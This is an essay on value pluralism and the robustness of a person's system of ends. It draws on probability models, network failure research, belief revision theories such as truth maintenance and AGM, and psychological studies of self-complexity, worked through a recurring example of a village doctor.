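Williams concluded that logic should allow for moral conflicts. Suppose a doctor ought to go to supper and ought to see a patient, but can't do both. It seems wrong to infer that she ought to do both, so Williams rejected the rule that lets us combine two "oughts" into one. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's account of moral conflict but finds this solution too crude, because it also blocks reasonable inferences. If the doctor ought to lock the clinic and ought to switch off the lights, it seems that she ought to do both.

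Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. People often needn't regret this. Someone who can see only one of two good films, for example, may not regret missing the other at all. The doctor's case is different because she made a promise, and her father can still reasonably expect something from her. So regret is appropriate for some defeated reasons but not others, and a pluralist has to explain the difference. Regret also doesn't show that the values themselves conflict, since the doctor could have kept her promise and looked after her patient if a colleague had been on call.

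### Do truths about values form a system?

Queloz argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that if values conflict, the truths about them may not fit together as truths about geography do. The paper asks whether language models can fill gaps in what they have learned by relying on links between truths. Queloz illustrates these links with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid has a single x, in the first column of the middle row. If you lose the information that the x isn't in the third column, you can work it out again from the facts that there is only one x, that it isn't in the top or bottom row, and that it isn't in the third square of the middle row.

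The same kind of link can spread an error. Queloz describes a principle, named after the medieval philosopher Walter Burley, by which a single false assumption can overturn any truth. Like the proof that a contradiction implies everything, it relies on either-or statements. In practice, people accept such a statement only because they believe one part of it, so when they give up that belief they should give up the statement too.

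Queloz thinks values give less of this help. A conflict between two beliefs about geography shows that at least one is wrong, but kindness and truthfulness can conflict without any mistake. He suggests that our values come from many traditions, so we shouldn't expect them to form a neat system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* attributes a similar view to Williams, who thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic moral theory. Queloz concludes that extrapolating about values will be harder for language models, and that people will have to judge for themselves what matters most in a given situation.

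Pluralists can still accept that the links among a person's ends matter. Two values that conflict in general can support each other in one person's life, as living near her parents and treating patients do for the doctor at the clinic. Pluralists can also accept Richardson's search for versions of ends that fit together, provided they allow that something may be lost in the end. But they reject the assumption that a better fit is always an improvement. If the doctor made her life more harmonious by ceasing to care about her father's birthday, she would be missing something, and she would have no reason to make it up to him the following week.

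### Coherence at a cost in robustness

If the sceptics are right, an agent should judge integration by its effects on her, and one of the most important is what she would keep after a failure. The doctor should link her ends where the links provide backups or help her find mistakes, and keep them apart where losing one would mean losing the rest. She needn't count a better fit among them as a further benefit. On Raz's view, she would still have reason to be able to pursue her ends effectively, but she can do that with several unrelated ends.

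The defenders of coherence disagree with only part of this. Broome's requirement rules out certain combinations of attitudes, but it doesn't require anyone to connect their ends. The man who sings in a choir, grows tomatoes and writes to a friend satisfies it as long as he takes the necessary means to each. So even if there is always a reason to be coherent in this sense, it isn't a reason to integrate one's ends.

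Sceptics and defenders of coherence's authority disagree when incoherence would protect an end. Suppose the clinic closes and the doctor believes that she could now live near her parents only by giving up medicine, which she won't do. She is incoherent if she still intends to live near them, but if she drops that end, she may not notice when the clinic reopens a year later. A sceptic can say that she should keep the intention if the chance of the clinic reopening is good enough. A defender holds that she has a reason to give it up, even though she might lose the end for good.

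She may be able to avoid the choice by hoping to live near her parents without intending to. Brunero points out that people who intend an end, unlike those who only hope for it, are under pressure to take the necessary means, so she could keep the hope without being incoherent. But without that pressure, she might stop looking for ways to get back.

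## How one failure spreads and how a system repairs itself

Sceptics about coherence recommend judging integration by its effects, which requires knowing how links affect an agent when something fails. Simple calculations give a rough idea of how much links help or harm. An agent's losses also depend on how easily she can repair the damage. Computer scientists have studied this kind of repair in programs that revise beliefs and plans.

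### Five supports for one end

Suppose the doctor's end of staying in the village has five supports, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing this year, independently of the others. If any one support is enough to keep the end, the probability that she loses it is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If she needs all five, the probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

With a single support, the probability of loss would be 0.1. Adding four more makes loss 10,000 times less likely if any one support is enough, but about four times more likely if all five are needed.

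In the next case, the five supports share a cause of failure. The village factory has a 5 per cent chance of closing, which would destroy all five at once. The table also covers cases where she needs two, three or four of the five.

| Supports she needs | Chance of losing the end, independent failures only | Chance with the factory added |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.050 |
| Any 2 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.050 |
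| Any 3 of 5 | 0.009 | 0.058 |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.127 |
| All 5 | 0.410 | 0.439 |

Under alternative support, the factory raises her risk from one in 100,000 to one in 20. The risk would be 14.5 per cent with one support and just under 6 per cent with two, but the next three together would lower it by less than another percentage point.

The table adds the factory to the risks she already had. We could instead keep each support's total risk at 10 per cent, with the factory accounting for half of it. If she needs only one of the five supports, her risk is still about 5 per cent. But if she needs all five, it falls from 41 to 27.5 per cent, because failures that happen together spoil fewer years than failures that happen separately. So a shared cause is bad when the supports are backups for each other, but it can help when all of them are needed. If the clinic can't run without both a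 nurse and a building, the doctor should prefer to have one funder pay for both.

People often assume independence without checking. Crutchfield (2020), in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, describes investment firms that borrowed heavily because their financial instruments seemed to reduce risk. The instruments relied on statistical independence, and when real markets didn't behave that way, the firms lost their wealth. Crutchfield thinks that parts generally become more correlated as a system grows more complex, and that nobody notices until the system fails. He supports this mostly with examples, and concedes that more structure means more fragility only under certain technical conditions.

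One defence is to choose supports that differ from one another. Whitacre and Bender (2011), in *Pervasive Flexibility in Living Technologies through Degeneracy Based Design*, recommend components that can stand in for one another at some tasks but not at others, a property biologists call degeneracy. Cells, for example, can break down glucose by two pathways that have different overall effects but can substitute for each other when necessary. Such components tend to have different weaknesses, so an unexpected shock is less likely to disable all of them. For the doctor, a second job at another clinic with the same funder would be a poor backup. Teaching medical students online would replace less of what she values in her clinic work, but would probably survive whatever closed the clinic.

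### Backups for every requirement

Most ends combine the two kinds of support. They need several things, and the agent may have more than one source for each. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models supply chains with this structure. An aircraft maker needs engines and navigation systems, and can buy each from a few suppliers. Those suppliers need parts of their own, and so on down the chain. Each supply relationship works with some probability *x*, called its strength.

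Suppose every product needs two inputs, and each input has two possible suppliers. If a fraction *r* of firms at one level can produce, then the fraction at the next level is

[1 − (1 − *xr*)²]².

The inner square is the chance that both suppliers of an input fail, and the outer square appears because the firm needs both inputs. If *x* is 0.9, the fraction settles at about 97 per cent however long the chain is, and if *x* is 0.85, it settles at about 86 per cent. But if *x* is below 27/32, or about 0.844, the fraction falls towards zero as the chain gets longer. Elliott and colleagues call this sudden drop a precipice. The network easily absorbs separate failures, such as a strike at one factory, but it can be destroyed if every relationship weakens slightly at once.

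This result matters to anyone who hopes to be safe by having a backup for everything, though it probably applies less to a person than to an economy. One reason is that people's plans don't have many levels. The doctor treats patients through a job, which depends on funding, which depends on a decision by the health authority, and the chain more or less stops there. Even with *x* at 0.8, well below the threshold, 82 per cent of firms at the third level can still produce, compared with 42 per cent at the tenth and about 1 per cent at the fourteenth.

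The other reason is that a single agent makes all the investments in her own links and bears all her own losses, so she is more like a planner than a firm. Firms can end up at the precipice when each decides for itself how much to invest in its relationships, but Elliott and colleagues show that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would never choose to be there.

### One central end, or several that support one another

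How well a system withstands a failure also depends on where its links are. Consider an agent with six ends. In one arrangement, a central end supports the other five, and each of them fails without it. In another, the six ends form a ring, and each has some worth of its own but needs help from its neighbours. We distinguish a ring in which help from either neighbour is enough from one in which an end needs both. The table gives the number of ends the agent loses.

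| What fails first | Central end | Ring, either neighbour enough | Ring, both neighbours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end at random (average) | 1.8 | 1 | 6 |
| The most connected end | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Two ends at random (average) | 3.3 | 2.4 | 6 |

Ends that support one another can therefore be the safest arrangement or the most dangerous, depending on how the supports combine. In the ring, every end has two links, so none is more connected than the others. The system with a central end falls between the safest and the most dangerous. Five times out of six, a random failure removes only one end, and that chance rises with more ends around the centre, so an agent could live this way for years and think her life was robust.

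The agent can also protect the centre. Suppose each end has a 10 per cent chance of failing by itself each year. In the safer ring, an end also fails if both its neighbours do, so its total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9 per cent. The outer ends in the centralised system have the same total risk if the agent reduces the centre's risk to 1 per cent. But she then loses everything one year in 100, compared with about one year in 450 in the ring. She can also badly misjudge how safe the centre is, as Mill did.

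*The Failure Tolerance of Mechatronic Software Systems to Random and Targeted Attacks* (Kasthurirathna, Dong and colleagues, 2013) summarises earlier work on networks in which a few members have many links and most have very few. These networks tolerate random failures well but break up quickly when their most important members fail. In the paper's own simulations of machines controlled by software, the most damaging strategy was to remove whichever component lay on the largest number of shortest paths between others, rather than the one with the most links. If ends behave similarly, an agent who wants to find her weak point shouldn't just count links, because an end with only two links may be the only thing that connects her work to her family.

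Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks*, studied networks with two kinds of link. Connectivity links keep a member working as long as they join it, directly or through others, to the network's largest cluster. Dependency links tie members together in pairs, so that if one fails, the other fails too. Their equations give the following results for a large random network whose members have four connectivity links each on average:

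- With no dependency links, the main cluster survives until 75 per cent of the members have failed at random.
- If half the members have a dependent partner, it survives until 50 per cent have failed.
- If all of them do, it survives until only about 22 per cent have failed.

Dependency links also change how the network collapses. Without them, the main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing. When every member has a dependent partner, the cluster still contains about 31 per cent of the original members just before the threshold, and then the next small loss destroys it. That loss cascades because each member that fails makes its partner fail, which cuts off other members, whose partners fail in turn. Dependency links also reverse the advantage of hubs under random failure, making networks with a few highly connected members more vulnerable than those with more evenly spread connections.

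*Percolation of networks with directed dependency links* (2016) extends the model to joint requirements, where a member depends on several others and fails if any one of them does. Connectivity links roughly correspond to alternative support, but the match is imperfect because a member in these models fails once it loses contact with the main cluster. The choir singer with his three unconnected ends would therefore count as having already lost nearly everything. The results apply to ends that need the rest of the system, not to ends worth pursuing alone.

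### Simon's two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses a parable to illustrate another way of limiting damage. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each. Customers phone often, and both men have to put down their work to answer. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and combines ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

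Suppose each man has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without interruption, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 units (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he finishes each without interruption nine times out of ten. Simon concludes that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

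That figure is about twice what Simon's assumptions imply. Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps on average and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is nearer 2,000. Simon's shortcut is to count five parts for each of Hora's attempts. That is roughly what an interrupted attempt uses, but most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten. The correction doesn't change the point of the story.

The parable assumes that stable units exist, that an interruption destroys only the unit in hand, and that the risk per part stays the same as the assembly grows. Simon says these assumptions aren't very realistic for evolution, his main subject, and probably understate the advantage of building in stages. He tells readers not to take the numbers seriously.

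The parable has a more important limitation when applied to a system of ends. It concerns interruptions while someone is building a watch, but a local failure usually happens to something already built. Hora's design does nothing to stop a failure from spreading through a finished watch. If a wheel breaks, his watch stops just as surely as Tempus's, because a watch needs all its parts.

Hora's watches are robust only in the sense that they are easier to repair than Tempus's. Suppose that opening a unit makes it fall into its ten components. To replace a wheel, Hora has to rebuild one small unit, the larger unit that contains it, and the watch, at ten steps each, or 30 in total. Tempus has to reassemble all 1,000 parts.

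Simon also gives an example in which the units do outlast the whole. When Alexander the Great died, his empire broke up into some of the major political systems he had assembled it from. An agent's ends could break up in the same way if each group of them had enough value without the rest. The doctor might give up on the life she had planned in the village and still have a working career and marriage.

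### Strong links within parts, weak links between them

The same paper describes a structure that does slow the spread of damage. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are strong and the links between them are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other parts affect it only through their overall condition.

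His example is a building whose outer walls are perfectly insulated. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the temperature is nearly even within each room but may still vary a lot between rooms. After a few days, it is nearly even throughout the building.

The doctor's life might have two such rooms. Her clinic work, her shifts and the junior doctors she trains depend closely on one another, and so do her marriage, her parents and her house. If a colleague leaves the clinic, her shifts change that week. Her family might notice only after months, through her tiredness or a smaller income, which would give her time to hire a replacement.

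Weak links therefore give her time, which protects her only if she uses it. If nobody replaces the colleague, the trouble eventually reaches home, just as the heat eventually reaches every room. Weak links also slow down help, just as walls let little warmth into a cold room from the one next door. If everything in one group fails, the other group can't do much to support it.

Kasthurirathna and colleagues cite engineering research which found that modular systems are highly robust only when a failure stays inside its module or when designers have provided alternative routes between components. Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, and his examples include molecules, economies and organisations. He gives no evidence about the ends of a single person, which may well be less separable.

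None of this requires fragmented beliefs, since the doctor can think about her job and her family together as often as she likes.

Near-decomposability can also make it easier to search for a repair. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations at random would need, on average, about fifty billion billion attempts. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. An agent whose plans have separate parts can likewise fix one part and move on to the next, provided she can tell that the first part now works.

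### Recording what each belief rests on

Before an agent can repair anything, she has to find out what a failure has affected. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that keeps track of this, now usually called a truth maintenance system. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) explains that the program stores items, which can be beliefs, desires or rules, together with the reasons for them. Each reason lists the items that must be present for it to apply, and may also list items that must be absent. The program accepts an item only if a noncircular chain of reasons supports it.

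Suppose the doctor has such a program, and it contains these reasons:

- If the health authority funds the clinic, the clinic will stay open.
- If the clinic stays open, she can live near her parents.
- If the clinic stays open, she can treat patients.
- If the hospital has a vacancy, she can treat patients.

The authority then withdraws its funding, so she removes the first item. The program finds that nothing else supports the belief that the clinic will stay open, and drops it. For the same reason, it then drops the belief that she can live near her parents. The damage stops at the belief that she can treat patients, which the program keeps because the hospital still supports it.

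This format distinguishes joint requirements from alternative supports, which the constraint score *W* couldn't do. The items listed in one reason are joint requirements, and separate reasons for the same item are alternative supports. Because circles are banned, the program would reject both the job and the car of the worker who wants each only for the sake of the other.

The program can make assumptions because some reasons hold only while something is absent. For example, it might accept that the doctor's parents will stay in the village as long as it has no sign that they are leaving. When a contradiction turns up, a companion program finds the assumptions that led to it and withdraws one that doesn't depend on any other assumption.

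### The same retraction without a record

The other main approach, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, does not record an agent's reasons for her beliefs. In the standard version, her set of beliefs includes everything that follows from them. She can add a belief, remove one, or revise the set to include a new belief while keeping it consistent. Whenever she removes a belief, she should lose as little else as possible.

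There are usually several ways to do that, so the theory also ranks beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up. Gärdenfors calls this ranking epistemic entrenchment. When she has to choose between two beliefs, she keeps the more entrenched one.

Take the first step of the doctor's retraction again. Doyle discusses an example of Gärdenfors's with the same form, about whether a man called Oscar will still wear his hat if it isn't raining. The doctor believes that the authority is paying and that the clinic will stay open. From the first belief, two either-or statements follow:

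1. Either the authority is paying or the clinic will close.
2. Either the authority is paying or the clinic will stay open.

Together these two statements imply that the authority is paying, because the clinic can't both close and stay open. So to stop believing in the funding, she must give up at least one of them. If she thinks the clinic can't survive without the authority, the first statement is more entrenched, and she gives up the second. She then also has to give up her belief that the clinic will stay open, because the second statement follows from it. If she thinks a charity would step in, the second statement is more entrenched, so she gives up the first and still believes that the clinic will stay open.

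Both methods reach the sensible answer, but the truth maintenance system looks up a reason, while the AGM theory relies on the ranking of two rather odd statements. If she hears of the charity's offer, she can add one reason to the truth maintenance system, whereas in the AGM theory she has to rearrange the ranking. The theory doesn't specify how the ranking should change when she learns something new.

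### Is it worth keeping track of reasons?

Philosophers call the first approach a foundations theory and the second a coherence theory. In this debate, a coherence theory is the view that an agent may keep a belief as long as it fits with her other beliefs, whatever led her to it.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman preferred the coherence approach partly for psychological reasons. In experiments, people seldom remember why they believe something, and they often keep believing it after the original evidence has been completely discredited. Harman thought this was reasonable, because people are entitled to keep a belief until they have a specific reason to doubt it. *The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors 2011, first published in 1990) also favors the coherence approach. According to Doyle, Gärdenfors held that the effort of tracking the sources of beliefs far outweighs the benefit, since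 people rarely have to withdraw a justification. He also thought that an entrenchment ranking could contain most of the useful information about reasons.

Doyle's replies are good, though he had an interest in defending his own program. A useful program need not think as people do, and recording reasons doesn't commit anyone to acting on them every time. The system can include Harman's principle as a standing reason to keep any belief that nobody has directly challenged. When all the reasons are of the simple kind, the time needed to update beliefs grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs that appear in the reasons. With a fixed entrenchment ranking, it can grow exponentially. For 30 beliefs, the cube is 27,000, while 2³⁰ is more than a billion. But when some reasons require other beliefs to be absent, Doyle's method may also take exponential time.

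Doyle's reply to the last argument bears most directly on robustness. Gärdenfors had discussed recovering reasons from the ranking by counting one belief as a reason for another if removing the first also removes the second. Doyle points out that this fails when a belief has two independent reasons, because removing either one leaves the belief in place. The definition would count neither the clinic nor the hospital as a reason for believing that the doctor can treat patients, so it misses the alternative supports she needs to know about after losing one.

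Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, go further than Doyle and argue that no theory can work with only an agent's beliefs and their logical relations, because revision must also consider the arguments that support each belief. But del Val (1994), in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. This suggests that neither side can win by pointing to a pattern of revision that the other can't represent, though it leaves open which method is easier to use.

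Whether recording reasons takes more effort than it saves, as Gärdenfors argues, seems to depend on how often justifications fail. Suppose the doctor has 100 beliefs, and recording the reasons for each takes a minute. Without records, she has to spend a minute reconsidering each belief whenever a justification fails. With them, she reconsiders only the six beliefs that the failure affects. The records take 100 minutes to make and save 94 minutes per failure, so they save time overall from the second failure onward. If there are fewer than two failures, Gärdenfors is right. Records are also less useful to someone whose ends have few links, such as the choir singer, who can easily see that losing the choir won't affect his tomatoes.

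The same reasoning applies to plans. In a report on planning for the US Air Force, Doyle (1994) holds, like Bratman, that some changes don't justify the trouble of reconsidering a plan. Doyle judges separately for each part of the plan whether a change justifies reconsidering it.

### Plans that are easy to repair

An agent can also prepare for repairs by choosing a plan that will need only small ones. *Supermodels and Robustness* (Ginsberg, Parkes and Roy, 1998) formalizes this idea. In logic, a model assigns true or false to each statement so that all the conditions of a problem are satisfied. An (*a*, *b*)-supermodel is a model in which, if any *a* or fewer of the assignments change, the agent can satisfy all the conditions again by changing at most *b* others.

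Suppose the doctor has three choices. She can work at the clinic or the hospital, live in the village or the city, and own a car or rely on the train. The clinic job requires her to live in the village. The hospital job requires a car wherever she lives, because from the village she would have to drive to her night shifts, and from the city she would have to drive to see her parents on Sundays, when no trains run.

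Four plans satisfy both conditions. For each plan, the table shows how many other things she would have to change if she lost one of her choices and had to switch to the alternative.

| Plan | Loses her job | Loses her home | Loses her transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, village, car | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clinic, village, train | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hospital, village, car | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hospital, city, car | 1 | 0 | 2 |

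The first and third plans are (1,1)-supermodels, because she can repair any single loss with at most one other change. The first two plans differ only in whether she owns a car. As long as nothing goes wrong, the car is a waste of money, since she can walk to the clinic. But if she had no car and lost her house in the village, she would have to change both her job and her transport.

Roy (2011), in *Fault Tolerant Boolean Satisfiability*, points out that a repaired plan may not be easy to repair again. Suppose the doctor starts with the first plan and loses her house. She moves to the city and takes the hospital job, which gives her the last plan in the table. If her car then breaks down for good, she can serve both ends only by going back to the village, where she no longer has anywhere to live. Neither of her two supermodels guarantees that she will still have a supermodel after one loss.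 Roy also defines plans that guarantee this after any number of successive losses, but the doctor's conditions don't allow one.

The guarantee also covers only *a* losses at a time. If the clinic closed and the doctor lost her driving licence in the same month, no change to the rest of the first plan would save it. A shared cause that produces two losses at once can therefore break a (1,1)-supermodel, just as it can break a set of backups.

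Ginsberg and colleagues showed that finding a supermodel is typically in the same class of difficulty as finding an ordinary model. For logical problems in general, that is already NP-hard, as is maximising coherence. They also found a general way to add conditions to a problem so that any solution to the stricter version is a supermodel of the original. The doctor could add two rules, to live in the village and to keep a car. Both plans that satisfy these rules are supermodels, so she needn't check each possible loss separately.

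Roy found that even in special cases where an ordinary solution is easy to find, a repairable one can be much harder to find. In one case, the conditions have forms like "if the doctor keeps this end, she needs at least one of these supports". A computer can quickly satisfy any set of these conditions, but deciding whether they have a solution that she could repair with one change is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. In another case, each condition involves at most two choices, as the doctor's do. Finding a plan that needs at most one further change is then easy, but allowing two makes the problem NP-complete. With only three choices, the doctor can check every plan by hand, so this matters only for much larger problems.

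Repairable plans may not exist when an agent has too many constraints. *Super Solutions of the Model RB* (2021) finds that, in large random problems, the expected number of (1,1)-repairable solutions drops from infinity to zero as the density of constraints passes a threshold. Every repairable solution is also an ordinary one, so adding constraints may eliminate all the repairable plans while some ordinary ones remain, but not the reverse. A busy person might therefore have a plan that serves all her ends but that she can't repair if part of it fails.

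The original definition treats every loss and every repair alike, which isn't realistic. The doctor is more likely to lose her job than the option of taking a train, and she can't repair this year's plan by having bought a house last year. In *Robust Solutions for Constraint Satisfaction and Optimization*, Hebrard, Hnich and Walsh extend the definition to allow for these differences, for example by requiring repairs to come later than the failure. Someone still has to list the possible losses in advance. Whitacre and Bender warn that if people build in flexibility only where they expect to need it, their foresight limits their resilience. The German professor's policies failed because of a change he had no reason to list.

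When a failure happens that nobody planned for, an agent has to look for a repair. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) tested three programs that do this for plans made of tasks and subtasks. Two solved every problem in a set about satellites, but none solved every problem in a set about rovers. In some of the unsolved cases, the program proved that no repair existed, while in others it ran out of time. A person who has searched for months for a way to live near her parents, and found none, usually can't tell whether there is no way or she hasn't searched long enough.

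## Evidence from people: self-complexity and conflicting goals

The models in the last section start from a known pattern of links, but psychologists studying real people first have to find the pattern. Most of their work concerns the parts of a person's self-image rather than her ends. Since the 1980s, they have used this work to test whether people whose lives are divided into separate parts cope better with a setback.

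### Linville's hypothesis

Linville (1985), in *Self-Complexity and Affective Extremity*, argued that people think of themselves in terms of several "self-aspects", such as roles, relationships and abilities. A person's self-complexity is higher when she has more self-aspects and when they are more independent. Linville predicted that people with low self-complexity would have larger swings in mood and in their opinion of themselves, both up after a success and down after a failure.

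There are two reasons to expect this. First, when a person's self-image has more parts, a setback in one part affects a smaller share of it. Suppose a student thinks of his life as school, sport, friendships with men and relationships with women, and his girlfriend leaves him. A quarter of his self-image suffers. If he had lumped all his relationships together, a third would. Second, bad feelings can spread between parts that a person connects. Suppose the coach drops a boy from the basketball team. If the boy sees basketball, leadership and friendship as parts of being a competent man, rather than seeing basketball as just one thing he does, feeling bad about basketball makes him feel bad about the rest.

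Spillover is a spread of feeling, so the failure of one end can affect how a person feels about another that never depended on it. This may have happened to Mill's love of music during his crisis.

### The card sort and the H statistic

To measure self-complexity, Linville gave people 33 cards, each with a trait such as "outgoing", "rebellious" or "lazy". They sorted the traits that described them into as many piles as they liked. They could put a trait in several piles or leave it out. One student later labelled his piles "creative", "alone", "with friends", "real-world survival" and "bad traits".

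The score comes from a formula in information theory:

H = log₂ *n* − (Σ *n*ᵢ log₂ *n*ᵢ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of cards, and each *n*ᵢ is the number of cards that share the same combination of piles. With two piles there are four combinations: only the first pile, only the second, both, or neither. H is roughly the number of independent yes-or-no distinctions needed to reproduce the sort.

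Suppose the doctor has eight cards, each naming a trait, and makes one pile to describe herself at the clinic and another to describe herself with her parents. If she puts the same four traits in both piles and leaves out the other four, H is 3 − (8 + 8)/8 = 1, and we only need to ask whether a card is in the clinic pile to know whether it is in the other. If she puts two traits in the clinic pile only, two in the other pile only, two in both and two in neither, H is 3 − (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/8 = 2, and we need to ask about both piles.

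### Linville's results

In the first experiment, 59 male undergraduates sorted the cards, rated their mood and abilities, and took a short test of analytical skill. The experimenter told half of them that they had scored in the bottom 10 per cent and the other half in the top 10 per cent, regardless of their real scores. She then pretended that the computer had lost their ratings, so they rated their mood and abilities again.

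Among the men who believed they had failed, those with lower self-complexity had a larger drop in mood (a correlation of 0.40) and in self-evaluation (0.60). After adjusting for their earlier mood, the less complex half averaged 51 on a mood scale of 0 to 100, and the more complex half averaged 58. Success had a weaker effect, which Linville put down to many students having expected to do well. In a repeat with 31 new students, the experimenter told them that they had scored in the top 5 per cent of Yale undergraduates. The less complex students were clearly happier afterwards, with an average mood of 69 compared with 63 for the more complex students.

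In the second experiment, 31 women sorted cards labelled with roles instead of traits, then recorded their mood every day for two weeks. Those with lower self-complexity had more variable moods (a correlation of −0.36), but their average mood was no better or worse.

In 1987 Linville reported a study of stressful events in people's own lives, rather than a minor failure on a laboratory test. More than 100 students took part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-Complexity Helps Take Sting From Stress* (1987). They attended two sessions two weeks apart, and Linville tested whether stress at the first predicted depression and illness at the second, after allowing for how depressed or ill they already were. After a lot of stress, students with higher self-complexity were less prone to depression, flu and other physical symptoms.

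These studies favour the view that keeping aspects of the self separate protects a person. They also give some support to Millgram's warning about a single organising project, because someone who thinks of herself only as a reformer would have few aspects to her self, all closely related.

### Seventy studies later

*Self-Complexity and Well-Being* (Rafaeli-Mor and Steinberg, 2002) reviewed 70 studies from 46 articles. On average, people with higher self-complexity had slightly lower well-being, although results varied a great deal between studies. The studies gave little evidence that complexity softened the effect of stress, and more evidence that it dampened the effect of good events, which Linville's hypothesis also predicts but which is not an advantage.

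Koch and Shepperd (2004), in *Is Self-Complexity Linked to Better Coping?*, defend the hypothesis by pointing out that it concerns what happens when something goes wrong. Many studies measured complexity and well-being only once, which can't show whether complexity helps after a setback. Studies that follow people over time can test this better, but they usually report their results in a form that Rafaeli-Mor and Steinberg couldn't include in the main analysis. This is a good criticism of the average, but Rafaeli-Mor and Steinberg had also counted how many of the excluded studies favoured the hypothesis, and that count didn't show a benefit either.

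Some of the most relevant studies concern serious loss, and their results also conflict. Koch and Shepperd describe research by Smith and Cohen on people whose romantic relationships had ended. People were less upset if their picture of themselves in the relationship overlapped less with the rest of their self-image. Morgan and Janoff-Bulman, however, found that overall self-complexity explained almost none of the differences in how people were coping after a trauma, though people whose self-image had many distinct positive aspects did better.

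### What H measures

The mixed results might be due to the measure, H. If the doctor uses four of her eight trait cards to describe herself at the clinic and the other four to describe herself with her parents, the two descriptions have nothing in common, so there should be very little spillover. Yet H is 1, the same as when the two piles were identical, because one question about each card is again enough to tell us which piles it is in. In *H as a Measure of Complexity of Social Information Processing*, Locke uses examples like this to show that H measures how unpredictable one pile is from another, not how different they are. Locke concludes that dozens of published claims about spillover are invalid.

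H also depends on how many traits people choose. If the doctor uses half the traits for each of two unrelated roles, H is 2, but if she uses 80 per cent of them for each role, H falls to 1.4. In one of Locke's studies, 126 students described themselves in four roles, and the number of traits they chose accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in H. Among students given mostly negative traits to choose from, depression had a correlation of 0.35 with the "complexity" of negative self-images. This was because the more depressed students chose more negative traits. When Locke controlled for the number of negative traits chosen, the correlation fell to 0.05.

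So the failures to find buffering don't show that spillover is unimportant. But if H can't distinguish identical aspects from opposite ones, Linville's correlations aren't good evidence for spillover either, though they may show that H predicts something about mood.

In *The meaning and measurement of self-complexity*, Rafaeli-Mor, Gotlib and Revelle (1999) had already proposed replacing H with two scores, one for the number of aspects and one for their overlap. Overlap is the share of the traits in one aspect that also appear in another, averaged over all pairs. For the doctor's three sorts, it is 1 when the piles are identical, 0.5 when they share half their traits, and 0 when they share none. In *Constructing a self* (Stopa, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the two scores were almost unrelated among 95 students (a correlation of −0.17), so combining them into one number hides how they differ.

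Overlap scores also have problems. Locke notes that someone who uses three quarters of the traits to describe every role will have an overlap of about 75 per cent even if the roles are unrelated. Pilarska and Suchańska (2014), in *Self-Complexity and Self-Concept Differentiation*, compared several of the usual scores in samples of students and young graduates, and concluded that the scores don't separate what people believe about themselves from how they organise those beliefs.

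### Later tests

The best evidence for buffering since 1987 comes from *Self-complexity and the authenticity of self-aspects*, a 2005 paper that repeated Linville's two-week design. Self-complexity again softened the effects of stressful events. But apart from stress, people with higher self-complexity were no better off, or were worse off. People whose self-aspects felt more authentically their own had higher well-being in both studies.

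The result for authenticity fits McCabe's objection to Millgram, that Mill's trouble came from a project others had chosen for him. It doesn't favour integration or separation, because a person's commitments can be her own whether or not they are connected.

*Components of self-complexity as buffers for depressed mood* (2007) reports two studies that followed people over time and scored the number of self-aspects separately from their overlap. The studies found some support for a revised version of the hypothesis, which is encouraging for Linville's general idea but weaker than the original claim.

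The newest evidence is less favourable. Loreth and Paffrath (2026), in *Independent and opposing effects of self-complexity and weight-based social identity threat*, ran two online experiments with larger-bodied people in Germany (405 and 335 participants). One group described only one aspect of themselves, "I am a larger-bodied person". Others also listed at least two more important aspects. Everyone then imagined a house party where someone at the next table glanced briefly in their direction, gazed at them while they ate, or made a nasty comment about their eating.

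In the first experiment, the insulting comment raised average anger from 0.8 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 6, but listing more aspects didn't reduce the harm. People who had listed more individual aspects reported fewer depressive symptoms whether or not they were insulted. An unplanned analysis also suggested that having several very positive aspects protected people from loneliness and depression after the comment. Neither result replicated in the second experiment.

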